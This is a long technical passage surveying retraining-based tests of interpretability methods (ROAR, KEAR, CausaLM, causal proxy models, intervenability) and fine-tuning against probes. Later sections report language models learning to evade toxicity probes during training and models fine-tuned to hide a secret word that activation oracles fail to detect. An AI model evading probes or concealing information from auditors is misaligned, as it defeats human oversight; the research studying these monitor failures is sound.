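A high score does not show how the classifier works either. If biographies that mention surgery nearly always mention hospitals too, an explanation based on "hospital" could help the simulator predict "surgeon" even if the classifier responds only to "surgery". A low score is also ambiguous, because the simulator sees only words that stand for the directions, such as the five words that activate each concept most strongly. Poché and colleagues suspect that this translation into words is the main bottleneck. If so, a method can score badly because its directions are poorly labeled, even when they describe the model well.

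## Retraining the explained model on modified data

A deletion test can also remove parts of a model's input. If an explanation marks certain pixels as the reason for the answer "zebra", an evaluator can blank them out and check whether the network still recognises the zebra. But the network wasn't trained on photographs with blanked-out patches, so its accuracy might fall because the evidence is missing or because the patches are unfamiliar.

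In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) blanked out a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on intact photographs fell from its normal 76.68% to 0.5%. A ResNet-50 trained from scratch on the blanked-out photographs reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels evidently held most of the information a network needs, so the first network must have failed mainly because the inputs were unlike its training data.

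Retraining solves that problem, but the evaluator then ends up testing a network that isn't the one the explanation describes.

### How ROAR works

Hooker and colleagues built a test on this idea and called it ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It grades feature attribution methods, which score each pixel by its importance to the network's answer. The simplest of them uses the gradient, the rate at which the class score changes with each pixel. The test has five steps:

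1. Train a network on the original images.
2. Score every pixel of every training and test image with the attribution method.
3. In each image, replace the highest-scoring pixels, say the top 50%, with an average colour.
4. Train a new network of the same design from scratch on the altered training images.
5. Measure the new network's accuracy on the altered test images.

Hooker and colleagues removed between 10% and 90% of the pixels and trained five networks for each setting, because accuracy also varies by chance between training runs. If a method finds the pixels that matter, accuracy should fall steeply, or at least more steeply than it does when pixels are removed at random.

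They first tried the test on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the answer, and ranked the features in exactly the wrong order. Without retraining, accuracy still fell quickly as they removed uninformative features, which made a terrible ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held steady until they had removed 75% of the features and only the informative ones were left.

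On real photographs, plain gradients and two other popular methods did no better than random removal, and often did worse. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which both combine the scores from 15 noisy copies of each image, did far better.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the original. They argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't fall, either the pixels didn't matter to the original or other pixels held the same information.

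### Two features with the same information

The second possibility is serious. Suppose a network classifies parcels as fragile or sturdy and receives two features as input, a red sticker (A) and a code on the label (B). Each is +1 for fragile parcels and −1 for sturdy ones, so they always agree. The original network happens to use only A, so A is the correct explanation for its output.

If we set A to 0 without retraining the network, its accuracy drops from 100% to 50%, which is chance. Under ROAR, we instead train a new network on parcels without A. The new network learns to use B and gets 100%, so A looks unimportant. An explanation that wrongly named B would get the same score, because the new network would then use A. An explanation that names both features gets the best score, even though the original network didn't use B, because a network trained without either feature performs at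 chance.

Hooker and colleagues point out that a sharp drop in accuracy at some level of removal can reveal a set of redundant features. The drop wouldn't show which of them the original network used, though. *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on another attribution method, describes ROAR as more an indicator of a dataset's key features than a measure of a particular model.

A ROAR score can also improve for reasons unrelated to the original model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred the attribution maps before removing any pixels. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the network. Yet in 81 comparisons over three image collections, one kind of blurring improved the average ROAR score 76 times and another 74 times.

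Song and colleagues trace this to the shape of the removed regions. Pixels removed using a blurred map form solid patches, which destroy more of a picture than scattered dots do. Shape can have a large effect even when no explanation is used to choose the pixels. When they removed a random half of each bird photograph, retrained networks were right 71% of the time if the pixels were scattered and 28% if they formed a single rectangle.

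Later versions of the test fill the holes differently because several studies had found problems with using one fixed value, as *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) notes. The outline of the holes can also reveal the class, as a bird-shaped hole would. A successor called ROAD ("remove and debias") tries to reduce this leak, but blurring improved ROAD scores too, in 76 and 78 of 81 comparisons.

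### Pixels that count against the answer

Methods with a sound mathematical basis surprisingly do worse than random guessing. In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) argue that this is mostly due to a flaw in ROAR. ROAR relies on the assumption that removing the pixels highlighted by a good explanation leaves almost no information about the image's class. But an explanation describes what the network has learned, and the network may not have learned everything useful in the data. Cai and colleagues call the information that remains after removal "residual information". It can come from redundant features, or from useful features that a poorly trained network failed to learn.

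They study one source, negative scores, most closely. A pixel gets a negative score if it counts against the answer, and ROAR removes these pixels last because it starts with the highest scores. Suppose 90 of 100 ship pictures show water, but only 30 of 100 bird pictures do. Water points to ships more than to birds, so it gets positive scores in the ship pictures and negative scores in the bird pictures. ROAR therefore deletes the water from the ship pictures and leaves it in the bird pictures.

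Before the deletion, 30 of the 120 pictures with water (25%) showed a bird. Afterwards, every picture with water shows a bird. The retrained network can learn that water means "bird", the opposite of what the original network learned. Its high accuracy then counts against the explanation, even though the explanation was right about the water. Cai and colleagues prove that shared features become more informative in this way, though one step of the proof uses an approximation.

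Parts of the object itself can also get negative scores. A classifier turns its raw class scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so the probability of each class also depends on the scores of the others. Suppose "zebra" and "horse" have equal raw scores without one patch of mane, so each has a probability of 50%. The patch adds 1 to the zebra score and 2 to the horse score. The probability of "zebra" becomes e/(e + e²), or about 27%. The patch's attribution for the final "zebra" prediction is negative because it lowered that probability, even though it raised the raw score.

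An experiment in the supplement to Hooker and colleagues' paper supports this account. They squared the scores of the three basic methods, which removes the signs but keeps the ranking by size, and the methods went from below random to slightly above it. Squaring can't explain the much larger lead of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Those two appeared to remove whole objects, so part of their lead may come from the advantage of solid patches that Song and colleagues found.

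### Keeping the important pixels

Cai and colleagues' main remedy is to reverse the test, in a method they call KEAR ("keep and retrain"). The evaluator keeps the highest-scoring pixels, blanks out the rest and retrains the model. A good explanation keeps accuracy high. This test is less demanding because an explanation has to find useful pixels, but not every pixel that could be useful.

Hooker and colleagues had tried the same idea and dismissed it because all methods got similar scores. Cai and colleagues reply that the comparison was unfair because it mixed methods that produce signed scores with methods that don't, and negative scores distort ROAR only for the first group. This made ROAR look better at telling methods apart than it was.

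They compared the two tests, with 90% of the pixels blanked out, on three small networks, each trained on a different set of images. Besides plain gradients, they tested SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over noisy copies of an image, and integrated gradients, which averages them along a path from a blank image to the real one. The table gives the accuracy of the retrained networks.

| Images | Method | ROAR: lowest-scoring 10% left | KEAR: highest-scoring 10% left |
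|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Random | 78.6% | 78.6% |
| | Plain gradients | 88.9% | 94.4% |
| | SmoothGrad | 89.3% | 97.3% |
| | Integrated gradients | 97.0% | 99.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | Random | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| | Plain gradients | 74.1% | 72.6% |
| | SmoothGrad | 84.2% | 83.5% |
| | Integrated gradients | 79.5% | 83.9% |
| STL10 (larger photographs) | Random | 60.2% | 60.2% |
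| | Plain gradients | 62.2% | 60.4% |
| | SmoothGrad | 65.9% | 62.7% |
| | Integrated gradients | 60.7% | 72.0% |

Every method looks worse than random under ROAR, where a low figure is good. Under KEAR, where a high figure is good, they all look at least as good as random. Integrated gradients does best on all three datasets, though its lead on CIFAR-10 is too small to mean much.

Cai and colleagues suggest that, for an effective method, the highest-scoring pixels should allow higher accuracy than the lowest-scoring ones. Comparing the two columns shows that only integrated gradients passes this check on all three sets. For plain gradients and SmoothGrad on the two sets of photographs, the bottom 10% of pixels were at least as useful as the top 10%, so these methods' poor ROAR results may partly reflect real flaws in the methods.

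Cai and colleagues treat the success of integrated gradients as a sign that KEAR works, because theory favours integrated gradients. Kumar and Ahuja have stronger evidence for their own test, which they checked using explanations of known quality. Integrated gradients may also have an advantage in KEAR, since it measures each pixel against the same blank value that KEAR uses to replace removed pixels.

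KEAR also retrains the whole network, so it doesn't solve the problem in the parcel example. If we keep only the label code, which the original network ignored, the retrained network still gets 100% accuracy.

### Retraining only the classification head

To keep the retrained model closer to the original, Cai and colleagues fine-tune the explained model's weights on the altered images instead of training from scratch. A stricter version, called KAFT-C, freezes the hidden layers and retrains only the last layer, the classification head.

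In the parcel example, suppose the original network's hidden layers pass on A and discard B. The table gives the accuracy under each test for a correct explanation, which names A, and a wrong one, which names B.

| Test | Explanation names A | Explanation names B |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the feature, no retraining | 50% | 100% |
| Remove the feature, retrain everything (ROAR) | 100% | 100% |
| Keep only the feature, retrain everything (KEAR) | 100% | 100% |
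| Keep only the feature, retrain the head (KAFT-C) | 100% | 50% |

Neither test that uses full retraining distinguishes the two explanations. KAFT-C does, because a new head can't use a code that never reaches it.

But retraining just the head succeeds only because the hidden layers discard B. If they passed B on and the original head simply ignored it, a retrained head could learn to use it, and the wrong explanation would score 100% again. A new head on frozen layers is in effect a probe for the classes, so it shares the weakness of other probes in measuring what information the layers carry, not how the original network used it. As with other probes, the evaluator must freeze any batch-normalisation averages as well as the weights.

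Freezing the hidden layers also leaves part of the problem that retraining was meant to solve, because these layers still receive images unlike any they were trained on. Hooker and colleagues removed a random 90% of the pixels from ImageNet images and found that a ResNet-50's accuracy was 0.5% without retraining and 63.5% after full retraining. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, accuracy was 13.0% when only the head was retrained. This comparison is rough because the two groups' set-ups weren't identical. Retraining more of the network reduces the effect of the missing pixels, but it also makes the result less informative about the original model.

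KAFT-C takes much less computation than full retraining. Cai and colleagues estimate a 100-fold speed-up over KEAR, assuming that KAFT-C uses 10% of the training data and 10% of the epochs, or passes through the data. They base this estimate on the number of images processed rather than measured time. In their small experiments, they retrained the head for 10 epochs on a tenth of the data, while full training took 30, 80 or 300 epochs on all of it. By the same count, the speed-up ranged from 30-fold to 300-fold. KAFT-C also requires attribution maps for only a tenth of the training images.

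Retraining only the head takes less computation, so the study could test more methods on two large ImageNet networks. It paired KAFT-C with a removal test that also retrains only the head and ranks pixels by the absolute value of their scores. On ResNet-50, the best method was a smoothed version of integrated gradients. Accuracy was 56.1% when only the half of the pixels it ranked highest were kept, compared with 50.1% for ordinary integrated gradients and 38.1% for a random half.

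SmoothGrad had mixed results on the same network. Keeping the highest-scoring half of the pixels gave only 31.9% accuracy, worse than keeping a random half. But removing the half with the largest absolute scores cut accuracy to 18.5%, far below the 38.1% for random removal. SmoothGrad seems to identify which pixels matter, but not reliably whether they raise or lower the prediction.

Ordinary integrated gradients nearly failed on the other network, a vision transformer called SwinT. Keeping the half of the pixels it rated most relevant gave 52.0%, compared with 45.4% for random pixels, and removing that half did slightly less damage than removing pixels at random.

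Cai and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The gradient may hardly change along most of the path from the blank image to the real one, so averaging adds little, or the effects of different pixels may cancel out. They give the example of the function (x₁ − x₂)². On the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the two inputs are equal, so both gradients are zero. Each input therefore gets a score of zero, although changing either one alone would change the result. The smoothed version leaves the straight path because it adds noise, and it reached 68.5% on SwinT.

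### Removing the training images behind a concept

Retraining can also help identify where a concept came from. If a network learned "snake" from a few thousand photographs, the concept might weaken or move when those photographs are missing. Konz and colleagues tested this in their retraining experiment.

Konz and colleagues trained 20 ResNet-18 networks from different random starting points on a tenth of ImageNet, about 128,000 images. They probed for "snakes" and for a visual pattern called "high-low frequencies", a boundary between a finely detailed area and a smooth one, such as fur against a plain background. They then used a method called TRAK to estimate how much each training image had contributed to the probes' outputs. They removed the 100, 1,000 or 10,000 images with the highest estimated contributions, retrained the networks and fitted new probes.

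Konz and colleagues looked at each concept's location, meaning the layers where a probe detects it best, and its sparsity, meaning how few neurons a probe needs. To measure sparsity, they set all but a chosen number of the probe's weights to zero and finished training with the rest. Even after they had removed 10,000 images, sparse and ordinary probes were about as accurate as before, and the researchers concluded that neither the location nor the sparsity had changed.

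The conclusion about location goes further than the experiment supports. After the removal, the experiment tested only the layer where both concepts had been easiest to detect. The concepts were still there, but they could have become stronger or weaker in other layers. The test for high-low frequencies also used only 20 images, so accuracy could change only in steps of five percentage points, and a modest decline might not have shown up.

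Konz and colleagues trained the new probes on the full set of concept images, including any snakes they had removed from the network's training data. A probe might recognise snakes from features the network had learned from other things, such as scaly textures and curved outlines. When the researchers limited the "snakes" probe to a few neurons, nearly all the highest- and lowest-ranked training images had a honeycomb texture that looks like snake scales.

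The training data contained only about 2,200 snake photographs, so most of the 10,000 removed images must have shown other things. A stricter test would be to train a network without any snake photographs and fit a "snakes" probe to it. If this probe were as accurate as the original, the original probe's accuracy would be little evidence of what the network had learned from the snake photographs.

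Konz and colleagues point out that TRAK gave most of the concept's images similar scores. If no image matters much more than the others, removing 8% of the data shouldn't make much difference. Their finding that the concept doesn't depend on a few special images therefore seems sound.

### The same data with a different random start

A concept can remain easy to detect after retraining even though its effect on the output changes. In *Can We Trust Concept-Based ECG Explanations?*, Jennah, Indjaren and colleagues (2026) tested this with a network that detects atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, in ten-second ECG segments. They used TCAV to check whether moving the activations towards a concept would raise the network's confidence in atrial fibrillation.

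The concepts were irregular timing between heartbeats, the share of abnormal beats, and how close a stretch was to a change of rhythm. Irregular timing is itself a sign of atrial fibrillation, so a CAV for it might detect the disorder instead. To guard against this, Jennah and colleagues fitted the CAVs only on stretches without atrial fibrillation. They then trained four more networks on the same data, changing only the starting weights and the order of the training examples.

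With three concepts at three depths, there were nine combinations. The table counts how many of the five networks gave each result.

| Concept | Depth | Raises confidence | Lowers confidence | Not significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular timing | Early | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| | Middle | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| | Final | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Abnormal beats | Early | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| | Middle | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| | Final | 4 | 0 | 1 |
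| Distance to rhythm change | Early | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| | Middle | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| | Final | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Jennah and colleagues count three combinations as replicated, four as reversed and two as inconclusive. Their rule requires a replicated result to be significant in all five networks, but one of the three, distance to rhythm change at the middle depth, was not significant in the original network. Only the other two, both at the early depth, are clear replications.

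The check for atrial fibrillation didn't predict which results would hold in the new networks. In the original network, distance to rhythm change lowered confidence at the final depth both with and without the check, but two of the four new networks gave significant results in the opposite direction.

Some of these reversals may be small. Jennah and colleagues judged significance from 200 CAVs fitted to each network, and with enough CAVs even a tiny difference from random directions becomes significant. Their table of the retrained networks gives the direction of each result but not its size. The CAVs may also have picked up different correlated signals in different networks. Either way, a user who read only the original network's explanation could not have known which parts would hold for a retrained network.

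The results are compatible with those of Konz and colleagues, who measured whether a probe could detect a concept, not how the concept affected the output. Five networks may all represent irregular heartbeats but use that information in different ways.

This experiment used unmodified data. A researcher who retrained the network once on edited recordings and saw an effect change direction might easily have attributed the change to the edits.

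### Old explanations after a model update

Companies often retrain a model because their data have changed, and they may still have explanations from the old one. Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, studied this situation with a fraud detector for online payments. The detector was an Isolation Forest, which treats a transaction as suspicious if a few random splits of the data are enough to separate it from the rest. The explanations ranked input features, not concepts, so the study is only indirect evidence about concept probes.

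Ozechi trained one detector on the earliest 60% of the transactions and never changed it. The later transactions formed four periods, in which more than half of the features had shifted but the relation between features and fraud had not detectably changed. To measure how faithful an explanation was, Ozechi replaced its five top-ranked features with typical values and recorded the relative change in the detector's score, which should be large if those features are important.

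For the unchanged detector, this effect shrank by about 9%, from 0.0349 in the first period to 0.0317 in the last. An explanation method can therefore become slightly less faithful to an unchanged model because the model's inputs have changed.

Ozechi also applied the old detector's explanations to retrained detectors. Replacing the features from the old explanations changed the retrained detectors' scores by 0.027 to 0.030. The change was 0.036 to 0.041 for features from the retrained detectors' own explanations and about 0.002 for random features. The old explanations therefore had 72% to 77% of the effect of the new ones.

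That gap was already present in the first period and didn't grow as the data drifted further, so much of it may come from replacing the detector rather than from the drift. An Isolation Forest splits the data at random, so two forests trained on the same transactions would also differ. Ozechi's comparison doesn't include a second forest trained on the original data, which would have shown how much they differ. The paper also describes the retrained detectors both as trained on a single period and as trained on all data up to that period, which makes it harder to tell how much their training data had changed.

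Ozechi recommends producing new explanations after every model update when accuracy matters. The ECG results suggest doing so even when the training data haven't changed.

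## Explanation methods that fine-tune the model

Some methods fine-tune a model to produce an explanation, rather than retraining it to grade an existing one, usually because the question is hard to answer with the original model. The explanation then comes from a changed model, so researchers have to show that it also holds for the original.

### CausaLM: a copy without one concept

Suppose a classifier sorts sentences by mood, and we want to know how much its answers depend on the gender of the person described. We can test this directly by switching the gender in each sentence and comparing the answers. This is easy for "Sara feels excited as she walks to the gym", but changing a concept like the topic of a film review means rewriting most of the text.

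Feder, Oved and colleagues (2021), in *CausaLM*, changed the model instead of the text. They took a copy of BERT and continued training it on the classifier's texts, with the loss

L = L_text + L_control − λL_treated

L_text is BERT's original training loss, mainly the error in guessing masked words. The other two terms are the errors of small classifiers that predict concepts from the copy's activations. L_control is the error for a concept the copy should keep, such as race, and L_treated is the error for the concept it should lose, such as gender. Each classifier learns to predict its concept as well as possible, but because L_treated has a minus sign, training changes the copy's weights to make gender harder to predict. All of the copy's weights can change, while the original model is kept unchanged.

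Feder and colleagues then trained one mood classifier on the original BERT and another on the copy. For each test sentence, they added up the absolute differences between the two classifiers' probabilities for each mood. They averaged these sums over all test sentences to estimate the effect of gender. If one classifier gives three moods probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the effect for that sentence is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6.

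For gender and race, they could check the estimates against the true effect, which they measured by switching names and pronouns. They used three versions of the data, with the concept unrelated, slightly related or more strongly related to the mood. The last column of the table gives estimates from iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which removes a concept from the activations without protecting any other.

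| Concept | Relation to mood in the data | True effect | Estimate from the copy | Estimate from INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | None | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| | Slight | 0.113 | 0.135 | 0.331 |
| | Stronger | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.437 |
| Race | None | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.591 |
| | Slight | 0.027 | 0.040 | 0.621 |
| | Stronger | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.650 |

The copy's estimates are all within 0.04 of the true effect, while INLP's are far too high, possibly because INLP also removes information about other concepts. But when race is unrelated to mood, the true effect is so small that an error of 0.03 makes the copy's estimate more than three times the true effect. One likely cause is that any two separately trained classifiers differ a little by chance. The method adds up absolute differences, so these chance differences can't cancel out and tend to raise the estimate.

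Feder and colleagues fitted new classifiers for the concept to check that the treated copy had lost it. These classifiers did very well on the original BERT and on a copy trained with L_text alone, but on the treated copy, the ones for gender were barely better than chance. They tested the control concept in the same way, and caution that such tests measure only whether a classifier can use the information.

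The tests also cover only the chosen concepts, and any other change in the fine-tuned copy would count towards the estimated effect. In an experiment on film reviews, protecting a second, related topic lowered the estimated effect of the removed topic from 0.207 to 0.190, so part of the original estimate was probably due to the second topic.

### Causal proxy models: a copy that imitates the original

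A causal proxy model is a copy of a model that also predicts how the original would respond if one concept in the text were different. Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, trained such copies of classifiers that predict a restaurant review's star rating. Each copy starts from the original's weights, and the original stays frozen during training. The data come from 2,299 real reviews and thousands of edited versions, in which people changed one concept, such as food quality, and tried to leave the rest alone.

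The copy is trained to match the original model's output on a real review. It is also trained to reproduce the original's output for an edited review, although it receives only the unedited text and a signal for the change. In one version of the method, the signal is an extra token at the end of the text. In the other, the researchers replace a block of the copy's activations with values from a different review, for example one in which the food is good. Distributed alignment search makes the same kind of swap, but it looks for the concept in a frozen network, while in this method training moves the concept into a block that the researchers chose beforehand. In BERT, they assigned each concept 192 neurons of one token in the tenth layer.

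Wu and colleagues tested the copies on new reviews, comparing the change in output that a copy predicted with the original model's actual change when given the edited text. For the BERT classifier, the best earlier method had an average error of 0.74. The copies had an average error of 0.45, or 0.63 when the researchers replaced the human edits with existing reviews whose labels differed in only one concept.

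They also tried a method that needs no copy, in which they asked GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to write the edited review and then ran the original classifier on it. With human edits as examples in the prompt, this was usually only slightly worse than the best copy. For an LSTM, an older type of network, it had a lower error than the copy with swapped activations (0.49 compared with 0.54). Feder and colleagues had used a changed model because generating such texts was impractical at the time. Current language models write far better than GPT-3, so there is now less reason to train a copy just to learn how a classifier's outputs respond to a concept.

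Wu and colleagues report that the copies do the rating task about as well as the originals. The BERT classifier had a macro-F1 score (an average of per-class scores) of 0.70, and its swapped-activation copy had 0.69. As with accuracy, though, models with similar macro-F1 scores can still give different answers.

Another of their results shows that the copies' outputs differ from the original's. The copies had lower errors when explaining their own behaviour than when explaining the original's. For the LSTM copy with swapped activations, trained without human edits, the error was 0.64 for explaining the original and 0.41 for explaining itself. The two errors would have been identical if the copy and the original had given the same outputs on all the real and edited reviews.

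### Fine-tuning so that corrections take effect

A doctor using an X-ray classifier may notice that it has missed fluid in the lungs and want to correct that concept, hoping to improve the diagnosis too. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues, 2024) introduces a way to make such corrections in an ordinary network and a measure of how much they help.

As before, f is the network up to some layer, g is the rest, and a = f(x) are the activations in between. A probe q predicts the concepts from a. If the user supplies corrected concept values c′, the method searches for new activations a′ that minimise

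λL_c(q(a′), c′) + d(a, a′)

The first term is large if the probe's predictions for a′ disagree with the corrections, and the second is the distance between a′ and the original activations. The result is activations close to the originals for which the probe mostly agrees with the doctor. The network then computes its answer from a′.

Intervenability is the average amount by which this reduces the network's loss:

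I = average of [L(g(a), y) − L(g(a′), y)]

where y is the correct answer. Suppose the network gives the correct diagnosis a probability of 0.5 before the correction and 0.8 after it. With the usual loss, −ln p, the difference is 0.69 − 0.22 = 0.47. A negative value would mean that correcting the concept made the diagnosis worse.

Laguna and colleagues then fine-tuned networks to make I larger. Training for I alone could harm ordinary predictions, so they minimised the ordinary loss minus I:

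L(g(a), y) − [L(g(a), y) − L(g(a′), y)] = L(g(a′), y)

The ordinary loss cancels out, and the network trains only on corrected activations. Nothing in this formula directly preserves its old predictions.

The layers up to the probe and the probe itself stay fixed. Only the later layers, g, are fine-tuned, on a small set of examples with concept labels. The activations at the probed layer would therefore match the original model's exactly by any measure, although g now uses them differently. Laguna and colleagues also give a more general formula that would change the earlier layers too, but they did not test it. The probe would then no longer fit the activations unless it was trained along with those layers.

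On chest X-rays, the tuned networks made better predictions even without corrections. Their AUROC rose from 0.789 to 0.808, and the average squared error of their probabilities fell from 0.444 to 0.314. On CIFAR-10, AUROC fell slightly, from 0.879 to 0.873. Even where tuning improved the predictions, it changed them, so the tuned network does not faithfully represent the original.

Fine-tuning changed the effect of corrections even more. Correcting concepts did not improve the original X-ray networks' answers, and the researchers suggest that those networks may not have relied much on the concepts. After fine-tuning, the corrections helped. The tuned network's dependence on fluid in the lungs seems to have come largely from the fine-tuning, so a doctor who watched it respond to a correction might wrongly conclude that the diagnosis depended on fluid before fine-tuning too.

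The X-ray task also makes corrections unusually informative. The network had to decide whether an image showed any finding at all, and the concepts were mostly individual findings, so a person who supplies the true values of those findings has nearly given the network the answer.

### The argument from copy to original

To apply an explanation of a copy to the original, one needs some or all of these premises:

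1. The explanation is correct for the copy.
2. The copy and the original give the same outputs on the inputs tested.
3. They would also give the same outputs on other relevant inputs, including edited ones.
4. Two models with the same outputs compute them in the same way.

The first three are enough for a claim about the model's behaviour, such as "worse service lowers the predicted rating by one star". A claim about its internals, such as "the tenth layer represents service", also needs the fourth.

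Researchers can test the second premise directly by measuring agreement or KL divergence. The third is harder to test because nobody can try every input, but Wu and colleagues provide direct evidence by comparing the copy's predictions with the original model's actual responses to edited reviews. The remaining error for BERT was 0.45, so the copy's predictions were still well short of exact.

The fourth premise is false. Suppose two networks each add two numbers, x₁ and x₂, that are either 0 or 1. The first stores both numbers in its hidden layer and adds them at the output, while the second stores only their sum in its hidden layer.

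| Input (x₁, x₂) | Stored by the first network | Stored by the second network | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |

The two networks give the same output for every input, so testing their outputs can't distinguish them. But a probe can read x₁ perfectly only from the first network, because the second represents the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) identically. If all four inputs are equally common, the best probe on the second network is right 75% of the time, since it can identify x₁ when the inputs sum to 0 or 2 but has to guess when they sum to 1. A researcher who expected some noise might well take 75% as evidence that the second network also represents x₁.

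One could object that a fine-tuned copy starts from the original's weights and should therefore stay close to it. But a loss that only compares outputs doesn't ensure this. Let the first network's two neurons hold

(1 − t)x₁ + tx₂  and  tx₁ + (1 − t)x₂

When t = 0, this is the original network. At t = ½, each neuron holds half of x₁ + x₂, and x₁ can no longer be read from them. The two neurons add up to x₁ + x₂ for every t, so the output never changes and the output-matching loss stays at zero. If another part of the training increases t, as a term for removing x₁ might, the output-matching loss will not counteract this.

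This is consistent with Lee and Kondor's theorem, under which models with equal outputs have last layers that differ at most by an invertible linear map. The theorem requires at least as many independent output scores as neurons in that layer, and this network has two neurons but only one output. Language models that score tens of thousands of possible next tokens can meet this condition, but a review classifier with five possible ratings and hundreds of neurons can't.

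Wu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a restaurant review that complains about loud music and tasteless decorations but praises the waiters and the pasta. Both the original BERT classifier and a copy trained with swapped activations rated it neutral. The researchers then measured how much the text contributed to a positive rating through the block of neurons they had assigned to each concept. The contribution through the noise block was −0.98 in the copy and +0.04 in the original. The contribution through the service block was +1.16 in the copy and +0.26 in the original. This is only one review, but the training is meant to produce differences like these. Finding where the copy represents noise therefore does not show where the original represents it.

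### A probe's score as a training signal

Some researchers fine-tune a model on the output of a concept probe to change how the model behaves. The model might learn activations that produce the desired probe output while keeping the unwanted behaviour. Anyone who relied on the probe would then be misled about the model.

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tested this on Gemma-3-1B, a small language model from Google. They kept the probe frozen and used LoRA, a form of parameter-efficient fine-tuning, to train the model on toxic online comments. In one method, the model wrote five replies to each comment, and training taught it to prefer the reply with the lowest probe score over the one with the highest. In the other, the model trained on the comments themselves, with the probe's score as a penalty:

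total loss = ordinary text loss + λ × probability of toxicity according to the probe

Afterwards, they tested the probe used in training, other probes fitted before training but not used in it, and new probes fitted to the tuned model.

Probes could still mostly detect toxicity after fine-tuning. With the penalty, the probe used in training became slightly less accurate, but newly trained probes regained the lost accuracy. With the preference method, probes remained more accurate when a probe had chosen the replies than when an ordinary text classifier had. Wehner and Fritz suggest that the model keeps the features it needs to tell the two replies apart. This isn't entirely convincing, because whether a probe or a classifier chose the replies, the training itself uses only the chosen and rejected texts, not the probe's output.

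The results come from a single training run per condition, and Wehner and Fritz describe them as noisy. Other studies have found worse outcomes, such as the 2026 experiment in which a frozen probe stopped flagging any harmful text. Gupta and Jenner, whom Wehner and Fritz cite, found that language models can learn to evade standard linear probes during reinforcement learning, but that some other probe designs resist this.

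Even a probe that stays accurate can't show for certain what has changed. Wehner and Fritz could not determine whether the preference method had removed the toxic processing or left it in place and only made the replies milder. A lower score on the probe used in training is especially weak evidence of removal, because the training selected for lower scores. New probes and tests of behaviour are more informative.

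### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model fine-tuned to answer natural-language questions about another model's activations. Training changes the oracle's weights but not the explained model's, much as training a probe changes only the probe. However, an oracle has far more capacity than a linear probe and can learn behaviors of its own.

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, studied oracles with a guessing game. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B, an open language model, to give clues about a secret word without saying it. They used five words (leaf, moon, wave, flag and book) and trained four copies for each word in different ways. These copies were the models to explain. The researchers trained one oracle on the activations of each copy and one more on those of the original Qwen3-8B.

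One would expect an oracle to do best on the model it had trained on. The results were the reverse. In the clearest case, with models trained only on the game and willing to give clues, the oracles named the secret word this often:

| Model whose activations the oracle trained on | Exact word | Exact word or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 94% | 99% |
| A copy with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
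| A copy with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

The "leaf" oracle was especially bad at naming "leaf" but could still name other words. The pattern also held for models with two secrets. Given activations from a model hiding both "leaf" and "moon", the "leaf" oracle gave "moon" a much higher probability than "leaf", and the "moon" oracle favoured "leaf". The differences were smaller for models trained to refuse direct questions about the secret, and all the oracles did worse on those models.

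A plausible reason is that the secret word left a trace in nearly all the activations the oracle was trained on but had nothing to do with the correct answers to its training questions. The oracle may have learned to ignore the trace.

The failing oracles' activations apparently still contained information about the secret word. When Bersia and Gaintseva fitted linear probes to those activations, the probes identified the word far more often than the 20% expected from guessing. However, each word came from only four fine-tuned models, so a probe could learn to recognise those models by some other feature. The researchers acknowledge this problem for similar probes fitted to the explained models, and it may affect the probes on the oracles too.

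The researchers got better evidence by switching off the oracle's fine-tuning in a few layers at a time and measuring the probability it gave the secret word. Switching it off in layers 18 to 23 raised that probability the most, while switching it off in early layers didn't raise it. So the fine-tuning seems to have changed how the oracle turns what it has received into an answer.

The study used one model and five words, and real secrets may behave differently. But an auditor who asked the "leaf" oracle about the "leaf" model might wrongly conclude that the model had no hidden word, and comparing the explained model's weights before and after would not reveal the mistake. In this experiment, the oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B was the better choice. Auditors could also plant a known secret in a test model and check whether their oracle finds it.

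### Models built to be explainable

If a company deploys the fine-tuned model in place of the original, the explanation describes the system that people use, so it no longer matters whether the two models compute in the same way. Wu and colleagues propose replacing the original models with their fine-tuned copies, which do the rating task about as well and produce better explanations of themselves.

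In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) suggest training general-purpose models so that their explanations become faithful, or at least easy to test. They argue that explanation methods applied to finished models have repeatedly looked convincing and then turned out to be unfaithful. The traditional alternative is to restrict a model's design so that a person can follow it, but such models often contain parts that nobody can follow, or perform too poorly for companies to adopt them.

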